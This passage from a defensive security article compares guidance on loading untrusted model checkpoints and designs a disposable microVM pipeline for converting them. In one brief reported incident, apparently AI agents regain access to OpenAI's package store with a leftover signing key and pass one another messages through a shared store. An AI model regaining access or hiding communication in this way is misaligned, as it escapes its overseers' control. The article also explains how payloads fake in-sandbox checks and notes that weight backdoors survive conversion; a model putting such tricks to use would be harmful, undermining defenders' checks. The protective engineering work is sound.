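These policies also settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. The developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and llama.cpp all say that they won't treat the dangers of untrusted models as vulnerabilities in their software. The TensorFlow developers add that whoever runs a shared server is responsible for designing the isolation between its customers. This is reasonable, because a library can't control the machine it runs on. But the people who know the loading code best are leaving the design of the sandbox to people who may never have built one.

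### Government guidance

In April 2024, the NSA and six other agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It advises organisations not to run a new model "right away in the enterprise environment", but to inspect it first in a "secure development zone", using approved scanners if any exist. It also recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, with firewalls that allow only listed connections.

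This is the most complete advice of its kind, and it rightly puts inspection before deployment, but the agencies don't define the zone. Development environments tend to hold source code, cloud keys and tokens for publishing software. A company could follow the advice by moving the first load from its office network to its developers' network, where a payload might be able to steal more.

Later guidance on AI supply chains recommends less isolation of models than earlier guidance did. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published it in October 2025. In March 2026 it issued an expanded edition with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. NCSC-NZ published the New Zealand edition as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

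The agencies tell organisations to quarantine outside data on "dedicated isolated systems" and to move it to internal systems only after testing. They don't ask for the same with models, although they describe how a malicious model file can run code when someone loads it. For models, they recommend safe file formats, trusted sources, scanners and performance tests. The agencies added the quarantine advice and the performance tests in March, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). Testing a model's performance requires loading it, and the agencies don't say where to do that.

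Quarantining data was good advice, as the attack on Hugging Face's dataset workers showed four months later. Leaving models out looks like an oversight, or perhaps the authors expected safe formats to solve the problem. They write that safe formats and loading modes "rarely have significant downsides", which is too optimistic for users of YOLO or flair, whose models the restricted loader often rejects.

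In the Australian government's security manual, the September 2026 edition of the chapter by the Australian Signals Directorate, *Guidelines for software development* (2026), requires developers to store AI models in a format that can't run code and to verify where the models came from. Developers must also keep development, testing and production environments separate, and validate saved data before loading it.

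The format rule would prevent every pickle attack on a program that loads only stored models. But an organisation that needs a model available only as a pickle has to convert it first, which means opening the pickle. The chapter has no rule for that step, and the validation rule isn't enough, because validating a pickle without loading it means using a scanner, and scanners miss some malicious files.

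### Standards documents

In its classification of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that scanning model files can help with some supply chain risks, but that finding a backdoor hidden in a model's weights will need new methods. It recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that a hostile model's output can do little harm. This helps against poisoned chat templates but doesn't address the risks of opening the model file.

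OWASP, a non-profit community that writes security standards for software, lists ten kinds of risk for applications built on language models. The third entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, recommends vetting suppliers, checking signatures and keeping an inventory of components. It cites HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service as an example. It also recommends monitoring shared model-development environments and names a scanner for the service's bot, but it doesn't recommend separating the bot's token from the program that opened the files.

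### Who has to follow the advice

None of the project policies binds users, but some of the rules apply to people who contribute code. For example, NVIDIA contributors can't use a comment to bypass the project's automated security checks, and PyTorch contributors must use its release procedures.

The NSA guidance is advice too. NSA (2024) announced it as support for owners of national security systems and for defence companies, and the guidance says that not all of it will suit every organisation. The 2026 supply-chain guidance likewise leaves organisations to choose their own measures. NIST's report classifies attacks and sets no rules for companies. OWASP's documents are voluntary, though a customer could put their recommendations into a contract.

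The Australian manual comes closest to an obligation. An older edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Information Security Manual* describes the manual as a framework that an organisation "can apply". But according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the government's protective security policy directs agencies to implement the manual's recommendations. The same policy requires agencies to reach a set level on parts of the Essential Eight, a shorter list of basic protections. The manual marks its rules on model files as outside that list, so they are probably less binding in practice.

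### The four practices compared

The table shows each text's advice on handling an untrusted model. "Partly" means the advice is more general or covers only some of the practice.

| Text | Isolation | No network | No credentials | Discarding the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | yes: "Prefer" a sandbox | no | no | no |
| TensorFlow | yes: "inside a sandbox" | partly: "Network isolation" between models on a shared server | no | no |
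| llama.cpp | yes: "Always" in a sandbox | partly: "Separating networks" on a shared server | no | no |
| PyTorch, for TorchServe | no: a container "does not guarantee isolation" | no | no | no |
| NVIDIA | yes: "isolate workloads" | no | partly: "least privilege" | no |
| Hugging Face | no | no | no | no |
| NSA and partners | yes: "secure development zone" | partly: "firewalls with allow lists" | partly: "least privilege" | partly: "irretrievable deletion" of models and keys |
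| NCSC-NZ and partners | for data only: "dedicated isolated systems" | no | partly: "least-privilege" for AI software | no |
| Australian Signals Directorate, manual | partly: environments "are segregated" | no | partly: "fine-grained permissions" for AI applications | no |
| NIST, supply-chain section | no | no | no | no |
| OWASP, supply-chain entry | no | no | no | no |

Five of the eleven texts clearly call for isolation. None calls for a sandbox with no network connection at all, and none explicitly calls for keeping credentials out of the sandbox. The general advice about least privilege implies that credentials should be kept out, but an engineer could easily read it as a rule about user accounts and leave a token in an environment variable.

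### Why hardly anyone asks for discarding

Discarding the sandbox is the practice these documents recommend least. The only partial match is the NSA guidance, which recommends deleting models and cryptographic keys once a process that exposes them has finished. This seems meant to avoid leaving secrets behind, and an organisation could follow the advice and still reuse a machine on which a model's payload had altered a library. The agencies also advise preparing to return a compromised system to its "last known good state", but that helps only if someone notices the compromise.

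None of the eleven texts explains the omission. They may be meant mainly for models in service, where destroying the environment would also end the service. The NSA guidance is about deployment, and much of TensorFlow's policy is about servers. Opening a file once to convert it is a different task, and none of the texts treats it separately.

PyTorch's developers give a reason for discarding machines only in the rules for their own releases, where they warn that an intruder could be waiting on a reused one. They also build every release from scratch, without saved intermediate files that an attacker might have altered, and accept that this is much slower. They keep the credentials for publishing releases out of the project's stored secrets, which adds a manual step. The program that merges approved changes may use its credentials only on short-lived machines. These rules are far more careful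 than the advice to "prefer a sandbox", and most of them would suit someone opening a stranger's checkpoint equally well.

TensorFlow's developers also warn that flaws in graphics processors might let an attacker leave malicious code running and tamper with other users' programs. If so, deleting a container might not be enough when the next job uses the same processor. Their only advice is to report such flaws to the manufacturer.

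### Advice too vague to follow

The advice to "use a sandbox" requires little. PyTorch's and llama.cpp's developers give a container as one example, so Hugging Face's conversion service met their advice on sandboxes in 2024 even though its container held the bot's token and had an internet connection.

PyTorch's policy links to a Google page for further instructions. An older copy of what appears to be that page, Google's *Sandboxing Code*, is mostly a list of tools such as gVisor and nsjail, with a line or two about each. It says the hardest part of sandboxing is deciding whether the risk justifies the effort. It doesn't explain which folders to share, which connections to block or what to do with the sandbox afterwards.

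Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for developers who add models to the browser, also asks for "a tight sandbox", but adds a rule about the model's output. Developers must assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, so they must either process the output in another sandbox or accept only simple types, such as a list of numbers. The rule is about hostile input rather than hostile model files, but it would work just as well for the program that receives converted weights from a loader.

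OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, each meant to be testable. One, for example, is to check that AI agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". Advice on sandboxes could also be testable if it replaced vague instructions such as "isolate workloads" with specific checks. An auditor can list the tokens inside a loading environment, try to reach the metadata service from it, and check after the job that the environment no longer exists.

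## A worked design that loads one file and discards the machine

An engineer who uses a sandbox still has to decide what to put into it, what to take out, and whether to reuse it for the next file. Reusing it after loading an untrusted pickle file is a bad idea, because nobody can tell from inside the sandbox whether the file changed anything. Loading each file in a new machine keeps any such changes from affecting the next one.

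### Checking a used sandbox from inside

After a service converts a checkpoint, checks run inside the sandbox can't reliably show whether it is still clean. Reading the log, looking at the exit code (the number a program returns when it ends, normally 0 for success), comparing the installed libraries' checksums with the expected values, and running a virus scan all rely on programs inside the sandbox. A payload that ran earlier could have changed any of those programs.

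This happened on a small scale in HiddenLayer's test of the conversion service, where the loaded file replaced the script's size check with a function that never reported an error. It needed no administrator rights. A payload could also write ordinary lines to the log, end the program with exit code 0, or replace the checksum function with one that returns the expected answer. If it gained root, it could alter the information the kernel returns to every other program, including a scanner that the engineer installs afterwards.

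An inspection from outside is harder to fool, because the host can stop a virtual machine and compare its disk with a clean copy while the payload isn't running. But harmless loads also change the disk by creating temporary files and caches, so someone would have to judge every difference. The comparison also requires a clean copy, and anyone who has one can start the next job from it.

Cleaning can also miss things that aren't programs. On July 19, agents got back into OpenAI's package store using a signing key that had survived a clean-up. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) describes how OpenAI had taken the store offline, revoked credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes, but left the encrypted key in a part of the store that anyone in the environment could read. A search for malicious programs could easily have missed it.

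### How many files a reused sandbox exposes

A simple model gives an idea of what reuse costs. Suppose that a share p of all files is malicious, that a service loads n files one after another in the same environment, and that the first malicious file takes control of it for good. A file then gets a clean environment only if every file before it was harmless. For the tenth file, the probability of this is (1 − p)^9. Adding up these probabilities for all n files gives the expected number that load in a clean environment, which is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. The expected number loaded after a malicious file is therefore:

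n − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

If one file in 1,000 is malicious and the service loads 1,000 files, it will load an average of about 368 files after the first malicious one. The average falls to about 11 if the rate is 5 in 226,310, based on the five malicious GGUF models in Malspark's scan. Those models would not have run code on loading, so the rate is only an example of how rare malicious files might be.

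Replacing the environment more often reduces the number quickly, as the table shows for 1,000 files in total.

| Files loaded in each environment | Expected number loaded after a malicious file, if 1 in 1,000 is malicious | The same, if 5 in 226,310 are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 11 |
| 100 | 48 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The risk behind the average of 11 is very uneven. About 98% of the time, none of the 1,000 files would be malicious and reusing the sandbox would do no harm. In the other 2% of cases, about 500 files on average would follow a malicious one. A service could therefore reuse its sandbox for years without trouble and then expose hundreds of customers at once.

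The model assumes that malicious files arrive at random, each with the same probability. This can overstate the risk of reusing a machine, since many payloads only steal a token and don't persist on the machine. But people are more likely to send a conversion service files they doubt than files they trust, so the share of malicious files there may be well above the average for the whole site.

The assumption fails for an attacker who has chosen a target. Anyone could ask Hugging Face's service to convert any public model, so an attacker could upload a malicious file and request its conversion within the same minute. The share of malicious files on the site doesn't affect whether this succeeds. If the attacker's file is the first of 1,000, the other 999 are converted after it.

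Reusing the sandbox matters much less for a person who converts three well-known models a year than for a public service, which needs to replace it after every file. Even if one file in 1,000 were malicious, the expected number of files that person loaded after a malicious one would be 0.003 a year. The person still needs to protect the machine from the file being loaded, but replacing the sandbox between files adds little protection.

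### Disposable machines in Qubes OS

Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, already works this way for documents and web pages. It runs programs in separate virtual machines called qubes. Qubes OS's *How to use disposables* describes a disposable as a qube that saves nothing for its next start. If someone opens a malicious email attachment in a disposable, the attachment infects that machine but not the one with the mailbox. When the user closes the program, Qubes deletes the machine.

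Users can also create a "named" disposable, which keeps running until they shut it down. This is useful for background services such as the network connection. But all the files a user opens in it before the shutdown share one environment, so for untrusted files it is no better than a reused container.

Phan (2020), in *Refactoring PDF Converter (and other scripts)*, asked whether the Qubes PDF converter should process each PDF in a separate disposable virtual machine, since running many machines would use a lot of resources. Marek Marczykowski-Górecki, a Qubes developer, replied that in a shared machine, one malicious PDF could read or change the others. He recommended separate machines and suggested reducing the resources each one uses by leaving out parts the converter doesn't need, such as the graphical desktop.

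Qubes has since made disposables faster to open. Version 4.3.0, released in December 2025, added "preloaded disposables" (Qubes OS, 2025). According to Qubes OS's *Disposable implementation*, the system starts a few machines in the background, pauses them and keeps them in a queue. Pausing the machines prevents a risk created by the queue, that the system might hand out a machine some program has already used. Nothing can use a paused machine without waking it, and when one wakes, Qubes marks it as used and removes it from the queue.

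### Turning a document into pixels

Files that come out of a disposable can still be dangerous. If a Qubes user edits a document in a disposable and saves it, Qubes copies the new version over the original, including anything a payload wrote into it.

Qubes therefore offers to convert PDFs and images. The disposable opens the file and sends back only a bitmap (a grid of colour values), and the user's own qube builds a new file from it. The program that receives the bitmap can be very simple, because it only has to read a width, a height and the right number of colour values. If a malicious PDF makes the disposable send something else, the user gets a page of coloured noise.

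Dangerzone, a free program for Windows, Mac and Linux, uses the same idea. Its creator, Micah Lee, compares it to printing a document and scanning it back in, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*. The foundation maintains the program for journalists, who can't follow the usual advice never to open attachments from strangers. Dangerzone converts more than 20 types of file, according to its website.

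*Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that the design assumes determined attackers will take control of the program that opens the document. That program therefore runs without a network connection or access to folders on the user's computer, and it can't change its own system files. Since version 0.7.0, it has also run on gVisor's substitute kernel. The developers tried virtual machines, which they consider the best form of isolation, but found them too much work to maintain on several operating systems.

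Converting a document to pixels makes the new PDF larger, and readers must run text-recognition software on it before they can search its text. Marczykowski-Górecki considered sending the words and their positions along with the picture. But every feature added to the output gives an attacker more to work with, and he warned that this one would need a careful definition of what the text may contain, so that no later program could interpret it as something else.

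Converting a checkpoint to safetensors can remove executable code, much as converting a document to a bitmap does. The converted file usually can't be used to resume an interrupted training run. A person also can't tell whether a billion weights make sense by looking at them, as they could with a page.

### Converting one checkpoint

The following steps convert a single PyTorch checkpoint in a Firecracker microVM. The host should hold no valuable data or credentials either, in case a payload escapes.

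1. A download program outside the microVM copies one exact version of the checkpoint without opening it. It calculates and records the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of its contents.
2. The host puts the checkpoint on a read-only disk image and creates an empty output disk of a fixed size.
3. The host starts a new microVM with these two disks and a read-only system disk, which holds Python, PyTorch and a short conversion program. The microVM has no network card, no credentials and no cache that it shares with other machines.
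4. The conversion program loads the checkpoint on the ordinary processor, with `weights_only` on, and picks out the arrays.
5. It writes them to the output disk as one safetensors file.
6. The host stops the microVM, if necessary by force when a time limit runs out.
7. A checking program outside the microVM reads the output with a strict parser (a program that rejects anything that departs from the format) and writes a new file from it.
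8. The host deletes the output disk and any other storage that the microVM could write to.

The hash has to come from outside the microVM because a payload could make a program inside it report a false hash. Calculating the hash before the load also records which version of the file the engineer tested, in case the publisher later replaces the file.

If the restricted loader rejects the checkpoint in step 4, the engineer can retry with `weights_only` off. The retry needs a new microVM, because the file may have exploited a flaw in the restricted loader before the load failed.

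A shared cache would connect machines that are otherwise separate. Horatau points out that OpenAI's agents ran in separate containers, yet all of them could write to the same package store and read what the others had written. They used it to leave one another messages without needing a security flaw. The engineer should install all the packages when building the system disk, so that the microVM does not need to fetch anything.

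The output disk needs a fixed size so that a payload can't fill the host's storage. A disk slightly larger than the checkpoint is normally enough, because the converted file holds the same numbers. Marczykowski-Górecki similarly warns that, in the PDF converter, too much data could exhaust the receiving program's memory and too little could silently remove half a page.

The output disk is also best left without a file system, the structure of folders and file names that an operating system keeps on a disk. If the microVM created one, the host's kernel would have to interpret it to find the file, and a malicious file system could exploit a flaw in that part of the kernel. The conversion program can instead write the safetensors file directly to the start of the disk. The checking program then reads the disk as a plain sequence of bytes.

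Stopping the microVM before the check also matters, because a payload that is still running could show the checking program a harmless file and then replace it.

### A short configuration

Firecracker can read its whole configuration from one file. According to Firecracker's *Getting started*, the file must specify a kernel and a system disk, and everything else is optional. An engineer can therefore leave out the network, though many published examples include it. The example in *Firecracker* (2021), a tutorial on starting a microVM quickly, has a network card and a writable system disk, neither of which a converter should have.

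```json
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "reboot=k panic=1 pci=off 8250.nr_uarts=0 init=/usr/local/bin/convert"
  },
  "drives": [
    { "drive_id": "system", "path_on_host": "system.ext4",
      "is_root_device": true, "is_read_only": true },
    { "drive_id": "input", "path_on_host": "checkpoint.img",
      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": true },
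    { "drive_id": "output", "path_on_host": "output.img",
      "is_root_device": false, "is_read_only": false }
  ],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 2, "mem_size_mib": 16384 }
}
```

The host starts the microVM with this command:

```
timeout --signal=KILL 600 firecracker --no-api --config-file convert.json > /dev/null
```

`convert` stands for the engineer's own conversion program, which is the first program to run in the microVM. It keeps temporary files in memory and restarts the microVM when it finishes, which makes Firecracker exit. The 16 GiB of memory is enough for a checkpoint of several gigabytes, but larger checkpoints need more.

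The `timeout` command ends Firecracker after ten minutes, whatever the program inside is doing. With `--no-api`, the host can't send a running microVM any other instructions, as iximiuz Labs' *Hands-On Firecracker* explains. This limitation doesn't matter here because the host only needs to stop the microVM.

The configuration adds protection by omitting the network card, Firecracker's optional direct channel between a microVM and its host, and Firecracker's own metadata service. That service can pass data such as credentials to a microVM, but only if someone sets it up.

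By default, anything a program writes to the microVM's text console ends up in Firecracker's own output on the host, so a payload could fill the host's disk with text. The setting `8250.nr_uarts=0` turns the console off, but Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* warn that code in the microVM can turn it on again, so the command discards the output. An engineer who wants to keep the output should send it to a file with a size limit.

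For regular use, Firecracker's developers recommend starting it through a second program called the jailer. The jailer's instructions show how to give each microVM its own user account, folder and resource limits on the host. A payload that escaped into Firecracker's process would then have very little access.

Before using the design on real files, the engineer should run a harmless test program in place of `convert`. The program should try to open a network connection, reach the cloud metadata address, and write to the system and input disks. If any attempt succeeds, the configuration has a mistake. The test takes a few seconds, so it can be repeated after every change.

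### Checking the converted file

The checking program has to treat the output as if an attacker wrote it. A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each array's name, number type and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The arrays' numbers follow the header.

The safetensors format is simple, but the 2023 audit found several ways to abuse it. One was to append data to a file so that it was valid in two formats. Dahlgren and colleagues published their report as such a file, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing example safetensors files.

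An attacker can also make a file with two meanings without appending data. Many formats begin with a fixed signature, and an attacker can choose a header length whose eight bytes match another format's signature. The library's limit on header length rules out some signatures but not all. A file can also list the same array name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects this, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file, and testing the file with one wouldn't show what the other loads.

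The table lists what the checking program can do about these and other problems.

| Problem in the output | What the checking program does |
|---|---|
| Extra data after the last array | copies only the bytes that the header accounts for |
| Header length that imitates another format | sets a low limit on the length and writes a new header |
| The same array name twice | rejects the file |
| Array sizes too large for the computer's arithmetic | uses arithmetic that detects overflow, and compares each size with the positions in the header |
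| Missing or unexpected arrays | compares names and shapes with those that the model's design requires |
| Values that aren't ordinary numbers, such as infinity | reports them and rejects the file unless the model is known to contain them |

Hugging Face's current library handles some of these cases, and its core is a good choice for the parser. The auditors found no code in it that bypasses the memory checks of Rust, the language it is written in. But it accepts infinite and undefined values, and Hugging Face responded to that finding by documenting the behavior. The library also accepts empty arrays, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them in legitimate models.

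After the check, the program should write a new file from the arrays it has read, much as Dangerzone builds a new PDF from pixels. The engineer's own software writes the new header, which contains no free text from the old one. Later programs therefore never read a file that came directly from the microVM. The checking program should also run without credentials or a network connection, in case its parser has a flaw.

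### What the check can't establish

A file can pass all these tests and still contain weights that the payload altered before the conversion program wrote them. Marczykowski-Górecki makes the same distinction for PDFs. He says the receiving program should verify that the data is "non-malicious", not necessarily "correct". By this he means checking that the data has the expected format.

Comparing the new arrays with the blocks of numbers in the original checkpoint would reveal a change made during the conversion, but the attacker also wrote those blocks and could have put altered weights in them from the start. Running the conversion twice and comparing the results can also miss tampering, since a payload can make the same change each time.

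Conversion stops the checkpoint's publisher from running code through the weights file, but it doesn't remove any hidden trigger in the weights, so the converted model deserves only as much trust as the publisher. Storing the hash of the original next to the hash of the converted file lets the engineer find and delete every copy of the converted version if the original later turns out to be malicious.

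People can easily forget this once the file has a safe format. Naming the file with its publisher and the word "converted" records what happened without implying, as "model-clean" would, that someone has examined the weights.

### The cost of a new machine for every file

A microVM starts in a fraction of a second, but copying the arrays takes longer. The design writes them once in the microVM and again after the check. For a 10 GB checkpoint on a disk that writes 1 GB per second, the second write adds about ten seconds. All the microVMs can share one system disk because none of them can change it.

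Building and maintaining the system takes more effort than running it. Someone has to write the conversion program, update the kernel, Firecracker and PyTorch, and repeat the tests. For a company that converts files every day, this work is small compared with replacing all its credentials after a theft. An engineer who needs only one model could follow the same steps by hand on a rented machine with no cloud role attached, copying the checkpoint onto it before disconnecting it from the network.

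### Starting from a clean snapshot

Some engineers prefer restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's state, to starting a new machine. This is as good as starting afresh if they took the snapshot before the machine opened any untrusted file and no microVM has been able to alter it since. They still discard the used machine, and the next job begins from a known state.

It is hard to know what a snapshot contains. AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that a Firecracker snapshot saves the disk and the memory of every running process, including background programs. If one of those programs had already received a token, or a payload was already running, every machine restored from the snapshot would start with that token or payload in memory. Firecracker's snapshot documentation treats the files as trusted, so the host has to protect them from tampering. A snapshot also preserves the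 running version of PyTorch, so the engineer has to make a new snapshot after each security update.

Qubes once created its disposables from a saved machine image but stopped doing so. The method didn't work with more than one virtual processor, and after an update to the underlying template, the next disposable took more than two and a half minutes to create. The developers also considered copying a running machine. In one test, each copy took less than a millisecond, but they objected that the copies shared too much information with the original and might run slowly. These objections concern Xen, the hypervisor that Qubes uses, and don't rule out snapshots in Firecracker.

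A normal start is still the better choice for converting checkpoints. A snapshot would save at most a second or so on a job that takes much longer, and the engineer would have another file to protect and keep up to date.

### Keeping evidence

Destroying the machine also destroys traces that an investigator might want, but the most important evidence, the payload, is in the original checkpoint. If the download program keeps that file, with its hash, source and download time, an analyst can load it in another isolated machine and record what it does. The payload might behave differently the second time, for example because it checks the date. But the microVM had no network connection, so the payload can't have received any code or instructions beyond those in the file.

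The host should also keep a record of each conversion. Useful entries include:

- the versions of the kernel, Firecracker and PyTorch, and the hash of the system disk
- when the microVM started and stopped, and whether the time limit ended it
- the result of the output check and the hash of the new file

A payload can't change these entries without escaping from the microVM. To protect them even if it escapes, the host can send them straight to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the host delete old ones. Console output and log files from inside the microVM may suggest things for an analyst to investigate, but the attacker could have written them.

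If the time limit runs out or the output check fails, the host can keep the output disk for an analyst instead of deleting it. Storing the disk unopened doesn't break the rule that no later job may use it. Saving the microVM's memory is harder, because Firecracker can only do it through the control channel that `--no-api` turns off. A team that wants to save memory must leave the channel on and make sure that only the host's own software can use it. Analysts should examine saved disks and memory in another disposable machine, since both may contain whatever the payload left there.

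### Models that can't leave their pickle

Someone may still need to run a model that safetensors can't hold. In *Securely serializing/loading untrusted pytorch models*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, the organiser of a machine-learning competition wanted to run contestants' models on an evaluation server. One reply recommended using a container without permissions, or accepting a text file of predictions instead of the model. Contestants would need the test data to make those predictions, and the organiser wanted to keep it secret. The organiser liked Docker because it can turn off the network, which would keep a model from sending the test data out.

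The conversion design needs only small changes to score contest submissions. Each submission gets a new microVM, with the test data on a second read-only disk. The output is a list of predictions, and the checking program accepts only the expected number of entries, each in a fixed numerical form. The organiser calculates the score outside the microVM and destroys the machine. A malicious model could still encode some of the test data in its predictions, so contestants should see only the score.

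A service that answers requests all day has to keep the model loaded, but it can give each customer a separate machine and destroy it when the customer has finished. This prevents the payload from collecting one customer's requests and revealing them to another, though it doesn't protect customers from the model they have chosen.

### Secrets that have already left

Destroying a machine can't undo the theft of a secret, so the design has to keep secrets off the machine from the start. Unless a payload escapes from the microVM, the output disk is its only useful way to send anything out.

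A payload could still hide data in the last digits of the weights, where it would hardly affect the model, and the file would pass every check. If the engineer then published the converted model, as Hugging Face's service did automatically, the attacker could download it and read the data. The system disk must therefore contain nothing private. It is easy to overlook the settings of Python's package installer, where companies with their own package servers sometimes store a password.

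If someone finds a password on the system disk, the engineer should assume that any checkpoint loaded while the password was there could have copied it. The engineer then has to revoke the password and build a new system disk without it.
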